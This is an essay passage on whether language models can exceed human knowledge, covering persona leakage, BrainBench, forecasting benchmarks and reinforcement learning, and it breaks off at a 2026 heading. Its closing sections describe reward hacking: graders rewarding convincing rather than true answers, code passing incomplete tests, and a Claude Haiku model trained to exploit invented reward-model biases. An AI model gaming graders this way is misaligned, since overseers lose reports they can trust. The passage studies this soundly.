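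This may also explain why the model capped at 1,500 failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 doesn't play like a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. If so, players near 1,500 fall short mainly because of things that none of them understand, and a vote among them can't supply the missing knowledge. As a rough check, the researchers measured how much people's moves varied in common positions, and the variation fell as the cap rose. That fits their explanation, but they compared only three caps, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

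Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The answers are in the passages, so a careful reader could have given them. They warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

### When the most probable answer reveals what the model knows

The chess models didn't need to know anything their players didn't, but the human ceiling concerns a model that knows more than the people it imitates. In some cases, the most probable answer reveals this knowledge.

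Suppose physicians read patients' files and say whether each patient has kidney disease, and a model has learned to predict their answers. The model can determine with certainty from a new patient's file whether that patient has the disease, although the physicians would not be sure. For simplicity, suppose also that physicians are equally likely to be right about sick and healthy patients.

| Physicians who give the right answer | Accuracy of a sampled answer | Accuracy of the most probable answer |
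|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% |

If physicians are right 55 per cent of the time, the model gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent, so the right answer is always the more probable one. A user who takes the more probable answer therefore learns the truth about every patient, although no physician is right much more than half the time.

If physicians are right 50 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, their answers are unrelated to the truth. A model that imitates them gives both answers the same probability, whatever information it has, so the user can't tell from its output which is correct.

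If a shared misconception leaves the people a model imitates right only 30 per cent of the time, the wrong answer is always the more probable one. Lowering the temperature to zero then reduces the model's accuracy from 30 per cent to zero.

A model will seldom be completely sure. Let $c$ be the probability it gives to the patient being ill, and $a$ the physicians' accuracy. The probability that a physician says "ill" is then

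$$q = ca + (1-c)(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2c-1)(2a-1)$$

If the model is 80 per cent sure that the patient is ill and physicians are right 55 per cent of the time, $q$ is 53 per cent. "Ill" is still the more probable answer, and a user who knew the physicians' accuracy could calculate the model's 80 per cent from the 53 per cent.

A small bias can reverse a lead of 53 to 47 per cent. If physicians are reluctant to diagnose the disease, and this lowers the probability of "ill" from 53 to 48 per cent, "healthy" becomes the more probable answer. The model's knowledge still affects the probabilities, but the user can no longer infer it from the answer. Such habits are one reason to compare the probabilities the model assigns to different test results instead of different opinions.

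If a user knows that most people get a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong, the user can exploit that shared misconception by choosing the model's less probable answer. But learning that most people get it wrong requires similar questions with known answers, and these don't exist for facts that nobody can check. When a question has more than two possible answers, knowing that the popular one is wrong also doesn't show which of the others is right.

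Questions with many possible answers can also be easier because the right answer doesn't need a majority. In the earlier example of a thousand hard questions, experts declined to answer 700, and their guesses on these would have been right 10 per cent of the time. Suppose one expert in ten would guess right on each of the 700, and the wrong guesses are so scattered that no single wrong answer is as common. The most probable guess is then right whenever the model has the knowledge to answer, which gives the user at least 650 right answers instead of the 70 from sampling.

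That is a large exception to the human ceiling, but it depends entirely on how people's wrong guesses are distributed. If two experts in ten would make the same wrong guess on each of the 700 questions, the most probable guess is wrong every time. The user also has to forbid "I don't know", which would otherwise be the most probable answer to most of the questions.

Voting is also more complicated with text than with chess moves, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model that picks the most probable word at each step may not reach the answer that most speakers would give. A user can avoid this by sampling a hundred answers at temperature 1 and counting how many agree in substance.

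Counting people's votes can't produce the right answer if nobody would give it. In ARC's example of overseers who believe that bad air causes flu, none of a thousand of their physicians would vote for a virus. The model could still predict whether a particular patient will recover by combining the physicians' guesses, if those guesses are slightly better than chance.

### Simulated people who know the melting point of aluminium

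Voting takes an accurate imitation and uses it differently. With leakage, the imitation itself is inaccurate, because the character knows too much.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) tried to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the middle value of many people's estimates is often close to the truth even when most of the individual estimates are far off. They created 1,500 simulated participants by combining 500 surnames with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. They wrote in each prompt that the participant could not consult any sources and should guess if unsure, and the model filled in the participant's answer at temperature 1.

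Aher and colleagues used ten general-knowledge questions. For five of them, they had human answers from an earlier study with 52 participants. The table compares the median human answers with those of davinci, a GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

| Question | Truth | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 | 136 | 206 |
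| Melting point of aluminium (°C) | 660 | 240 | 435 | 660 |
| 100°C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 | 100 | 212 |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 | 327 | 687 |
| Speed of sound in air (m/s) | 343 | 333 | 348 | 343 |

The spread of the answers differed even more than the medians. For aluminium, the middle half of the real people's answers covered a range of 532 degrees, and davinci's covered 887. For text-davinci-003 the range was zero, so at least half of its simulated participants gave the same answer, 660. Its range was also zero for the other nine questions, including the number of chromosomes in a dog (78). ChatGPT also gave exact answers to all ten questions. GPT-4 did so for eight and rounded the speeds of sound and light.

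Real people don't answer like this, so the later models failed as imitations. Aher and colleagues call this failure a "hyper-accuracy distortion". As another example, they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. In the story, the child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour, gets 3,982 hours, and correctly converts this to 166 days.

They suspect that OpenAI's training to make its models more truthful caused the distortion, because it was stronger in models that had presumably had more of that training. They couldn't test this properly, since OpenAI hadn't published the details and the models may have differed in other ways. A model also has to know the answers. The smallest instruction-trained model they used gave a median answer of 10 bones.

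The wide spread of the base model's answers doesn't show that it imitated people well either. Its median answer for 100°C in Fahrenheit was 100, while the real people's median was 200. Some of its errors may have come from gaps in its own knowledge rather than from accurately imitating people's mistakes.

### Can base models "unknow" things?

Kang and colleagues prefer base models for simulating people, but they list ignorance among the hardest human characteristics to reproduce. They write that both base and instruction-trained models struggle to "unknow" what they know when they take on a persona. For example, a simulated pupil may not have a real pupil's difficulties with a problem, or may not try a typical wrong method. Kang and colleagues say that base models do reproduce many typical mistakes, but usually less often than real people make them. They present this as an observation, without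 measurements.

If Kang and colleagues are right, real base models don't fully satisfy the first premise of the human ceiling argument, that a model outputs what the speaker would say. They are exploring a correction in which a second model estimates how likely a person with the given background is to know a fact. The correction would accept the base model's answer with that probability, and otherwise have the base model try again without the fact. This would bring the character's knowledge closer to a real person's, which is useful for simulating pupils but works against eliciting superhuman knowledge.

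Instruction training has a more mixed effect on simulation than Aher and colleagues' results suggest. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models' predictions of how groups of people answer multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. Instruction training improved the predictions where people mostly agree and made them worse where people differ. Larger trained models did better overall than their base versions. However, the researchers asked the trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each option, and never asked them to answer as one of those people. A model might correctly state that few people know the melting point of aluminium and still write a character who knows it.

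### Characters who should not have heard

Two tests from October 2026 found the same kind of gap between what models say a character knows and what they have the character do.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Xiao Zhang, 2026) puts the information hidden from the character in the prompt. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics talking in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks, and writes the character's reply.

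A character might mention a warehouse by chance, so every scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. Xiao Zhang counted how often the replies contained the fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they contained the twin's fact. A score of 100 would mean every reply used the hidden fact, and guessing would score zero.

Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the average was 67 points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when the character couldn't hear it. Most of these models answered correctly when asked separately whether the character had understood. In one reply, the character complains, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

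Larger models weren't better at this. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score for speech in an unknown language, where higher is worse, rose from 14 points for a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 for one with 9 billion. The smaller model may have scored lower because it was less able to use the foreign sentence.

The best proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below one point in the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed below six. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but 3 when it reasoned more before answering. Some low scores rose when the prompt's format changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from zero to 21 points for unheard speech, and the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B went from zero to 62 with a new layout alone.

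Xiao Zhang's explanation is that novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things the characters failed to notice, so a model trained on fiction learns to continue a scene using all of its facts. When the prompt asked models to write the line as the scene's author, they leaked nearly as much as in role-play. If this explanation is right, some leakage occurs because the model predicts what an author would write, and authors know more than their characters.

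Leaving the hidden speech out of the prompt stopped the leak completely, but a user can't leave out knowledge that a model has from training. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated survey respondents can ignore such knowledge. They told each persona that it had never heard of a certain item, such as psyllium husk, a real food supplement, and then asked it to rate the item from 1 to 7. The same persona also rated an invented item with a similar name, "Psyllyer humb".

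In a separate test on two models, the personas never claimed to recognize the real item in 192 questions. But their ratings were inconsistent with this ignorance. Across five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, the personas rated real items with a good record an average of 0.32 points higher than the invented ones. The difference was positive for 72 of the 88 items and, on average, for every model.

Real items with a bad record show more clearly what leaked. Personas rated real household chemicals with a bad record 0.57 points lower for safety than invented ones, but they rated their likelihood of buying from real companies with a bad record 0.63 points higher than from invented ones.

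Lee and colleagues use these differences to estimate two effects. If a familiar name raises all ratings equally, and knowledge of an item's record raises good items as much as it lowers bad ones, half the sum of the two differences measures familiarity and half the gap between them measures knowledge of the record:

| | Good record | Bad record | Familiarity | Knowledge of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
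| Household chemicals | +0.29 | −0.57 | −0.14 | +0.43 |
| Companies | +0.51 | +0.63 | +0.57 | −0.06 |

The personas' ratings for chemicals seem to have reflected what is known about the real products, while those for companies seem to have reflected only that the names were real.

These effects are small compared with those for expert personas free to use their knowledge, who rated the good items at least 2.8 points above the bad ones. Real names may also sound more trustworthy than invented ones, and Lee and colleagues didn't ask people who had never heard of the items to rate them. Their results are still good evidence that telling a persona it doesn't know something doesn't make its judgements independent of the model's information. A persona's ratings can therefore reveal some of that information even when the character sincerely denies having it.

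### Would superhuman knowledge leak too?

These studies show that a model can write things an individual speaker wouldn't know, but they don't show that its answers can go beyond what people know. People had already written down every leaked fact. Anyone can look up the melting point of aluminium, the safety record of a household chemical is public, and the sentence about the mirror was in the prompt.

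That matters because the mixture formula offers a simple explanation for some of the leakage. Suppose a prompt for an ordinary participant leaves 30 per cent of the weight on quiz sheets and reference works, which always give the right melting point, and only 5 per cent of ordinary participants know it. The model's answers will be right

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 33.5 per cent

of the time, far more often than a participant's. But if the question is about an alloy whose melting point nobody has measured, reference works don't contain the answer and participants can't know it. Both terms are then close to zero, even if the model could work the answer out.

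Training for accuracy might cause a different kind of leakage. If developers train a model to answer correctly in any voice, it might give its characters information nobody has written down. Aher and colleagues' questions can't distinguish between these explanations, because all the answers had already been written down.

A model's own knowledge seems more likely to leak into a persona's judgements than to appear as facts no person could state. The ratings of household chemicals changed even though the personas never mentioned any hazard. Similarly, a simulated physician might estimate kidney disease better than a real one, because the model's own estimate affects the number it writes. Researchers could test this by having a model play real physicians whose track records are known, giving it patient files those physicians have already judged, and comparing both sets of estimates with later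 test results. If the simulated physicians were consistently more accurate, knowledge beyond the human ceiling would have leaked into their estimates.

Without such results to compare, a user would find it hard to recognize a leak. Unanimous answers from simulated people who ought to disagree suggest that the model isn't imitating them faithfully, but they aren't evidence that the answer is true, because the model may have taken all of them from the same mistaken reference work.

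## Can a prompt do without a human speaker?

A character reveals what it shouldn't know only when the model imitates it badly, so a user can't rely on such leaks. A better prompt would be one in which no person's beliefs determine the next words. It could list hard questions with correct answers that no person knew, and end with a new question. Or it could begin a document that records events instead of opinions, such as a table of results or an instrument's log.

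### A list of answers nobody knew

In 2022 Burns imagined a set of very difficult questions whose answers a model knows and people don't. Suppose someone had the true answers and put them in a prompt with the questions, then added a new question of the same difficulty. Burns predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly too, perhaps after slight changes to its training. A good predictor should continue a run of correct answers with another correct answer. Christiano agreed with this prediction in the comments on Burns's post, though he was less sure how easily anyone could read the truth from the model's activations.

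Weaker versions of the effect are already known. Codex wrote better code after correct examples than after buggy ones, and 20 truthful examples made Alpaca more truthful. In both cases, people already knew the right answers.

Correct answers are much better evidence of a superhuman source than a description such as Jane's IQ of 9,000, which anyone can write. Suppose an expert would guess 10 per cent of these questions right and a superhuman source would get 99 per cent right. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds of a superhuman source by 9.9. If the model starts with odds of one to a million, eight correct answers raise them to about 92 to 1.

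The model can draw this conclusion only if it has the knowledge to distinguish eight correct answers from eight guesses.

### Who checked the answers?

Burns could suppose that someone had the answers, but a user has to get them. The obvious method is to have people check possible answers and keep the ones that pass.

Two descriptions of the source then fit the list. On the first, $T$, the source writes true answers. On the second, $C$, it writes whatever human checkers accept. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ questions $q_i$ with answers $a_i$, the odds between them are

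$$\frac{P(T \mid \text{examples})}{P(C \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(C)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid q_i, T)}{P(a_i \mid q_i, C)}$$

If the checkers made no mistakes, both descriptions predict every answer in the list equally well. Each fraction in the product is 1, so the product is 1 however long the list is. (The human simulator ties with the direct translator for the same reason.)

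Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of $C$, because people approved most of the answer keys in its training text. The odds will still be 99 to 1 after 10,000 examples. On a new question where checkers would accept a particular false answer, the model will give that answer 99 per cent of the time. Mistakes in the list raise the odds in favour of $C$ further, since $C$ predicts them and $T$ doesn't.

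The list can still be very useful, because people can often recognize a right answer they couldn't have found, such as the factors of RSA-2048. On a question like this, $T$ and $C$ both predict the correct answer, so the tie does no harm. The model's answers are still limited, but by what people can check rather than what they can work out.

A user can also construct questions with hidden answers, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors. The list then contains answers that nobody could have found from the questions alone. But the user knew them, so the list fits "what the person who set the question knew" as well as it fits "the truth". Any other way of obtaining answers has the same problem, because the list always fits "the output of whatever process supplied the answers" too.

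Burns wanted the model to represent the truth internally, whether or not it output the true answer. He thought it might do so if it assigned a non-negligible probability to a truthful superhuman speaker having written the text. A 1% chance might be enough for that, but a user who reads only the output would rarely see the benefit.

### Answers that come from events

Some questions that nobody could answer when they first came up have since been answered. In a prompt, a user could list forecasting questions from past years, each with the evidence available at the time and the eventual outcome. Experts are sometimes wrong, so these examples would distinguish the truth from what experts believed at the time.

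Suppose the model compares two possible sources for such a list, one that writes what happened and one that writes what experts expected. It predicts the experts' favourite outcome with 95 per cent confidence and assigns that outcome a 70 per cent probability of happening. An upset multiplies the odds on the first source by 0.30/0.05 = 6, and an expected outcome multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. Ten questions with three upsets favour the first source by about 25 to 1, and twenty questions with six upsets favour it by about 650 to 1.

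Experiments run after a model's training data ends can play the same role. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of competing research ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The correct answer for each pair came from experimental results, so it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the ideas. Without further training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52 per cent of the time. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it reached 77 per cent on 1,585 test pairs, each containing at least one idea published after its original training data ended.

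This was further training rather than a prompt, but Hubinger and colleagues count such training as another possible way to condition a model. The training may have taught GPT-4.1 a new skill instead of bringing out information it already had. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45 to 54 per cent, which suggests the examples don't help much unless the model already has considerable ability or recent knowledge.

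On 45 pairs about language processing, a system combining the trained model with a search for relevant papers scored 64.4 per cent, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9 per cent, a difference of only seven pairs. A team made up of the best expert on each topic reached 60 per cent. The system also scored 63.6 per cent on 35 unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have seen in training. The evidence that the system beats experts is encouraging, but the sample is small.

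Labels of this kind can therefore bring out better estimates than experts make on questions that experiments or later events settle, but they don't help with questions that nobody ever checks. The user took every outcome from a record, so "what is true" and "what people later recorded" fit the list equally well. The two can give different answers to a question such as whether a king whose remains are lost died of poison, because people may have recorded only what historians believe. The list gives the model no reason to prefer the true answer to the recorded one.

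### Records instead of testimony

With the other kind of prompt, the user asks for the record directly. In the earlier example of kidney disease, the model assigned an 80 per cent probability to the patient being ill, but only 53 per cent to a physician saying so. If the user instead ends the patient's file with the heading of a perfectly reliable laboratory test, a good predictor will assign an 80 per cent probability to a positive result.

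A technician may still type the result, but like the astronomer at the telescope, the technician has seen something nobody could have known an hour earlier. The text depends on the patient's condition, so the model has to use its own estimate of that condition to predict the text.

Human beliefs affect some records more than others. A share price depends on what traders think a company is worth, so a model that predicts tomorrow's price has to predict their opinions, including their mistakes. A published table of results depends on which experiments researchers chose to report. If journals prefer positive results, a faithful predictor will assign too high a probability to positive results. A thermometer's log is less affected by opinion, though an accurate prediction of it will include the thermometer's faults.

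### Choosing between real and altered results

The best evidence that records can bring out more than experts know comes from neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) created a test called BrainBench from the abstracts of 200 papers published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result. They might change "decreases" to "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions.

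The researchers didn't ask the models which version was true. They calculated how surprising each version was to the model, using a measure called perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(X) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the words or parts of words in the text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each one given those before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely words. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

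The 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent correct, and each did better than the 171 human experts, who averaged 63.4 per cent. Counting only answers from people who rated their own expertise on the item in the top fifth raised the human score to 66.2 per cent. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as far larger ones, and base models beat their assistant versions by two to four percentage points.

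The line "You are a neuroscientist with deep knowledge in neuroscience" came before every abstract, so the prompt included a human persona. The persona didn't limit the models to a neuroscientist's forecast, because both versions of each abstract describe a completed experiment, and a neuroscientist who has finished an experiment knows the result.

The items that were difficult for the models also differed from those that were difficult for the experts. Item difficulty had an average correlation of 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. If the models had been simulating an expert's guess about the result, the same items should have been difficult for both.

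A model might instead have remembered the real abstract or noticed awkward wording in the altered one. Luo and colleagues found no sign of memorization, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online beforehand. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the altered results, so awkward wording probably doesn't explain most of their success. Scientists also write an abstract's opening after they know the result, so the opening may hint at it. The experts read the same openings, but a model may be better at picking up the hints.

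Luo and colleagues report that combining the experts' and models' judgements gave better results than either alone, so the models' estimates didn't include everything the experts knew. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studied such combinations on 100 further pairs written by GPT-4. The models' lead over the experts was smaller on these pairs but still clear.

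### How much of this is pattern recognition?

In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love repeated the test with GPT-2, a much smaller and older type of model. They trained a version with 124 million parameters entirely on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, using a vocabulary fitted to the subject. It scored 63 per cent, about the same as the experts, and a version with 774 million parameters scored higher than they did. Since the training data ended before 2023, these models couldn't have seen the published results.

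*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order excelled on BrainBench, and *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their judgements agreed more with those of ordinary models than with those of experts. Neuroscientists don't read papers backwards, so it is hard to describe these models as imitating an expert's reasoning. They seem to have learned which results tend to go with which methods.

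These findings support the case for records but also suggest a limit. A model that relies on regularities in the literature will do best when a new result resembles old ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a result predicted with high confidence might be only an incremental advance. Such a model could assign a low probability to a discovery that overturns the literature, even in a faithful table of results.

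BrainBench also gives the model both candidate results. A user who wants an unknown result has to think of the possibilities or have the model generate them. Comparing perplexities requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

### Asking the model for its prediction

Models have shown less of an advantage when researchers asked them directly. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the effect sizes the experiment found, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

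*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions all came from papers published after March 2025, by which time the tested models' training data had ended. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14 and 26 per cent right, and human experts got about 20 per cent. Background information chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but background the models wrote themselves often lowered it.

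The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the experiments they rated least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent however predictable they rated an outcome. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the difference in perplexity was larger.

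The models' probabilities for records may contain knowledge that is missing from their stated opinions, but these results don't establish this. Choosing between two abstracts is much easier than answering an open question or predicting a number, and the results came from different models. A fair comparison would give the same base model the same experiments in both forms, first as a neuroscientist's forecast and then as a choice between reported results.

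### Forecasting against the best people

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models' forecasts of world events with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

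Results from forecasting tournaments also support this. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and projected that AI systems might overtake them by mid-2027. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

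The claim of parity needs some qualification. Good Judgment, a superforecasting firm with a stake in the result, reasonably objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which had already claimed parity for its own system, calls ForecastBench a relatively easy test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says tournament results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

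A model's forecasts bear on the human ceiling if they contain information that people's forecasts don't. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets and questions generated from databases of economic figures, armed conflicts and share prices. On the market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which summarizes what traders believe. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. A system could therefore score well on these questions by staying close to human opinion. The database questions are better evidence because forecasters have to predict a figure that the database will record later.

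Earlier models benefited from seeing human forecasts. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), 12 models together did about as well as 925 people on 31 forecasting questions. In a separate study, GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate when shown the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still.

Much of current systems' strength seems to come from doing research. Telling the Future describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to predict the Pope's travels. A person with enough time and the right languages could have used the same sources. This breadth is valuable and may produce better estimates, but it isn't evidence that a prompt has elicited facts that humans couldn't find.

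Changing the forecaster's opinions doesn't seem to help. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute said that an AI told to pretend it expects rapid AI progress raises all its estimates about AI without really working out the implications.

### Models that have never read about the outcome

Long-range forecasts are harder to test because the results can take fifty years to arrive. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that telling a modern model to forget later events doesn't reproduce real ignorance of them.

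Training only on older text avoids this problem. The GPT-2 models trained on neuroscience papers up to 2022 are a small example. Their test included a comparison with experts, but it covered only one year and one field. Models such as talkie, whose training text ends in 1930, would allow a test covering a much longer period. Researchers could show such a model real and altered results from 1930s experiments and compare its choices with predictions that scientists published at the time. The tests of historical models described earlier measured how surprising later events were to the models, which doesn't show whether the models could have predicted those events better than people at the time.

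Even a good result would cover only outcomes that people eventually recorded. It would show that a model can make better estimates than people can with the same evidence, but it couldn't show that the model's answers are truthful about things nobody ever finds out.

### What no instrument records

Answers to some questions go unchecked because the events they describe never happen. A government may want to know what would have happened under a different policy, but only the results of the policy it chose are on record. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game and change a single decision, which they can't do with a real country.

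Other facts leave no trace in any record that people keep. Hubinger and colleagues compare the training data to a camera's output and point out that there is no way to access information that could never have entered that data. For instance, a camera never shows the wall it hangs on. The model may have information about the wall, because the wall affects where the camera points, but no picture it predicts will include the wall. Developers could add another camera and train the model on its pictures too, so this limit depends partly on which instruments people can build.

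Records can sometimes show the consequences of a fact that nobody can state. ARC's imaginary overseers, who blame flu on bad air, would never mention a virus, but their hospital keeps a list of admissions. A model that knows how viruses spread could predict the next names on the list better than any physician. The overseers would benefit from its knowledge without learning that viruses exist.

Suppose someone swaps a diamond for a glass copy that gives the same readings as the real stone on every existing instrument. A model that knows about the swap will predict the same instrument log as it would for the real diamond, so the log won't reveal the swap.

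## Does the limit hold for assistants trained beyond imitation?

To get more than human opinion from a base model, a user has to find a text, such as an instrument log, that depends more on the facts than on anyone's beliefs. Most people instead use assistants, which developers have trained further by reinforcement learning. This training makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether or not a human author would have written them. An assistant's output is no longer simply a prediction of what a speaker would say, which weakens the first premise of the human ceiling argument. How much this raises the limit depends on how answers are scored.

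### What a reward does to a prediction

A common version of this training also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting probabilities. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the base model's probability for answer $y$ to question $x$, $r(x,y)$ the answer's score, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best trade-off between score and penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

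Training multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score, then rescales the results. If every answer earned the same score, the model would remain a pure imitation.

Suppose experts share a mistake, and a base model imitating them gives the mistaken answer a 60 per cent probability and the right answer 1 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of an answer that scores 1 against one that scores 0 by about 22,000. If the scorer can recognize the right answer, its probability rises from 1 to 99.6 per cent. If the scorers are experts who share the mistake, the mistaken answer rises above 99.99 per cent, and the right one falls below one in a million. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove the limit set by human knowledge or make the model repeat the experts' mistake almost every time, depending on who or what gives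 the scores.

The formula describes an ideal end point, but in practice a model learns only from answers it produces. A right answer with a probability of 1 per cent will appear about ten times in a thousand attempts, but one with a probability of one in a billion may never appear during training. Many developers think that further training mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood how true this is. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn from scratch how to solve difficult chess puzzles.

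A small card game in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) shows how repeated training can go well beyond the data it started from. The player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Of the eight equally likely sequences, four start with a diamond, and one of these wins. The four that start with a heart produce two wins on average. So one winner in three starts with a diamond, and a perfect predictor asked what a winner plays first will choose a heart two times out of three. It usually misses the better opening because most players who start with a diamond make later choices that lose.

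A larger model or more games by the same players would not help, since the prediction is already correct, but training the model on its own winning games does. After opening with a diamond, the model always continues with diamonds, so that opening now wins every time. Each round of training doubles the odds of a diamond opening, from 1 to 2 at the start to 512 to 1 after ten rounds. The model ends up winning almost every game, while the random players won three in eight. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated training of this kind leads to the best possible play in a broad class of games where a win or loss comes only at the end.

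Training on its own output can also teach a model which things it doesn't know. In another of their examples, an expert trader acts on private information and always makes a profit. A model that sees only the trades and the profits learns that every trade succeeds. When it plays the trader without that information, it has to buy or sell at random, expects a profit either way, and loses half the time. GPT-3 made the same kind of mistake when it gave confident directions to a supermarket. If the model trained on the results of its own trades, it would learn that half of them fail. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an assistant's expressions of doubt better match what the model knows, if the scores depend on whether its answers are right.

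### Rewards from a checker and rewards from approval

Nobody has to know the answer in advance if a checker can verify it. In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won, and programs that started from random settings have reached superhuman strength by playing, without human games to copy. In mathematics, the checker can be Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. For code, it can be a suite of tests that runs the program.

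These checkers aren't equally strict. A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, so a program can pass every test and still fail elsewhere. Lean is much less likely to accept a faulty proof, but it verifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement matches the open problem. If it doesn't, the model will be rewarded for correctly proving a different statement.

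Training with a proof checker such as Lean also rewards proofs rather than honest reports. A model may have good reason to think that a conjecture is true without being able to prove it, and it would get no reward from the checker for saying so.

Most questions have no such checker, so developers use scores from human graders or from a reward model, a program trained to predict what graders will approve. Training on these scores can still produce some answers that no grader could have found, because people can recognize a good solution they couldn't have come up with themselves. But when graders can't assess a claim, training rewards whatever they find convincing. An assistant that says what graders accept will then score at least as well as one that tells the truth, just as it would on a list of answers that people have checked.

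A deliberately distorted example shows how far a model can learn a grader's preferences. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model developed a general tendency to do what reward models favour, even in cases it hadn't trained on. No cook would put chocolate in every dish, so the model had gone beyond imitating human authors, but it hadn't gained any knowledge of cooking.

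### Open problems that AI systems solved in 2026

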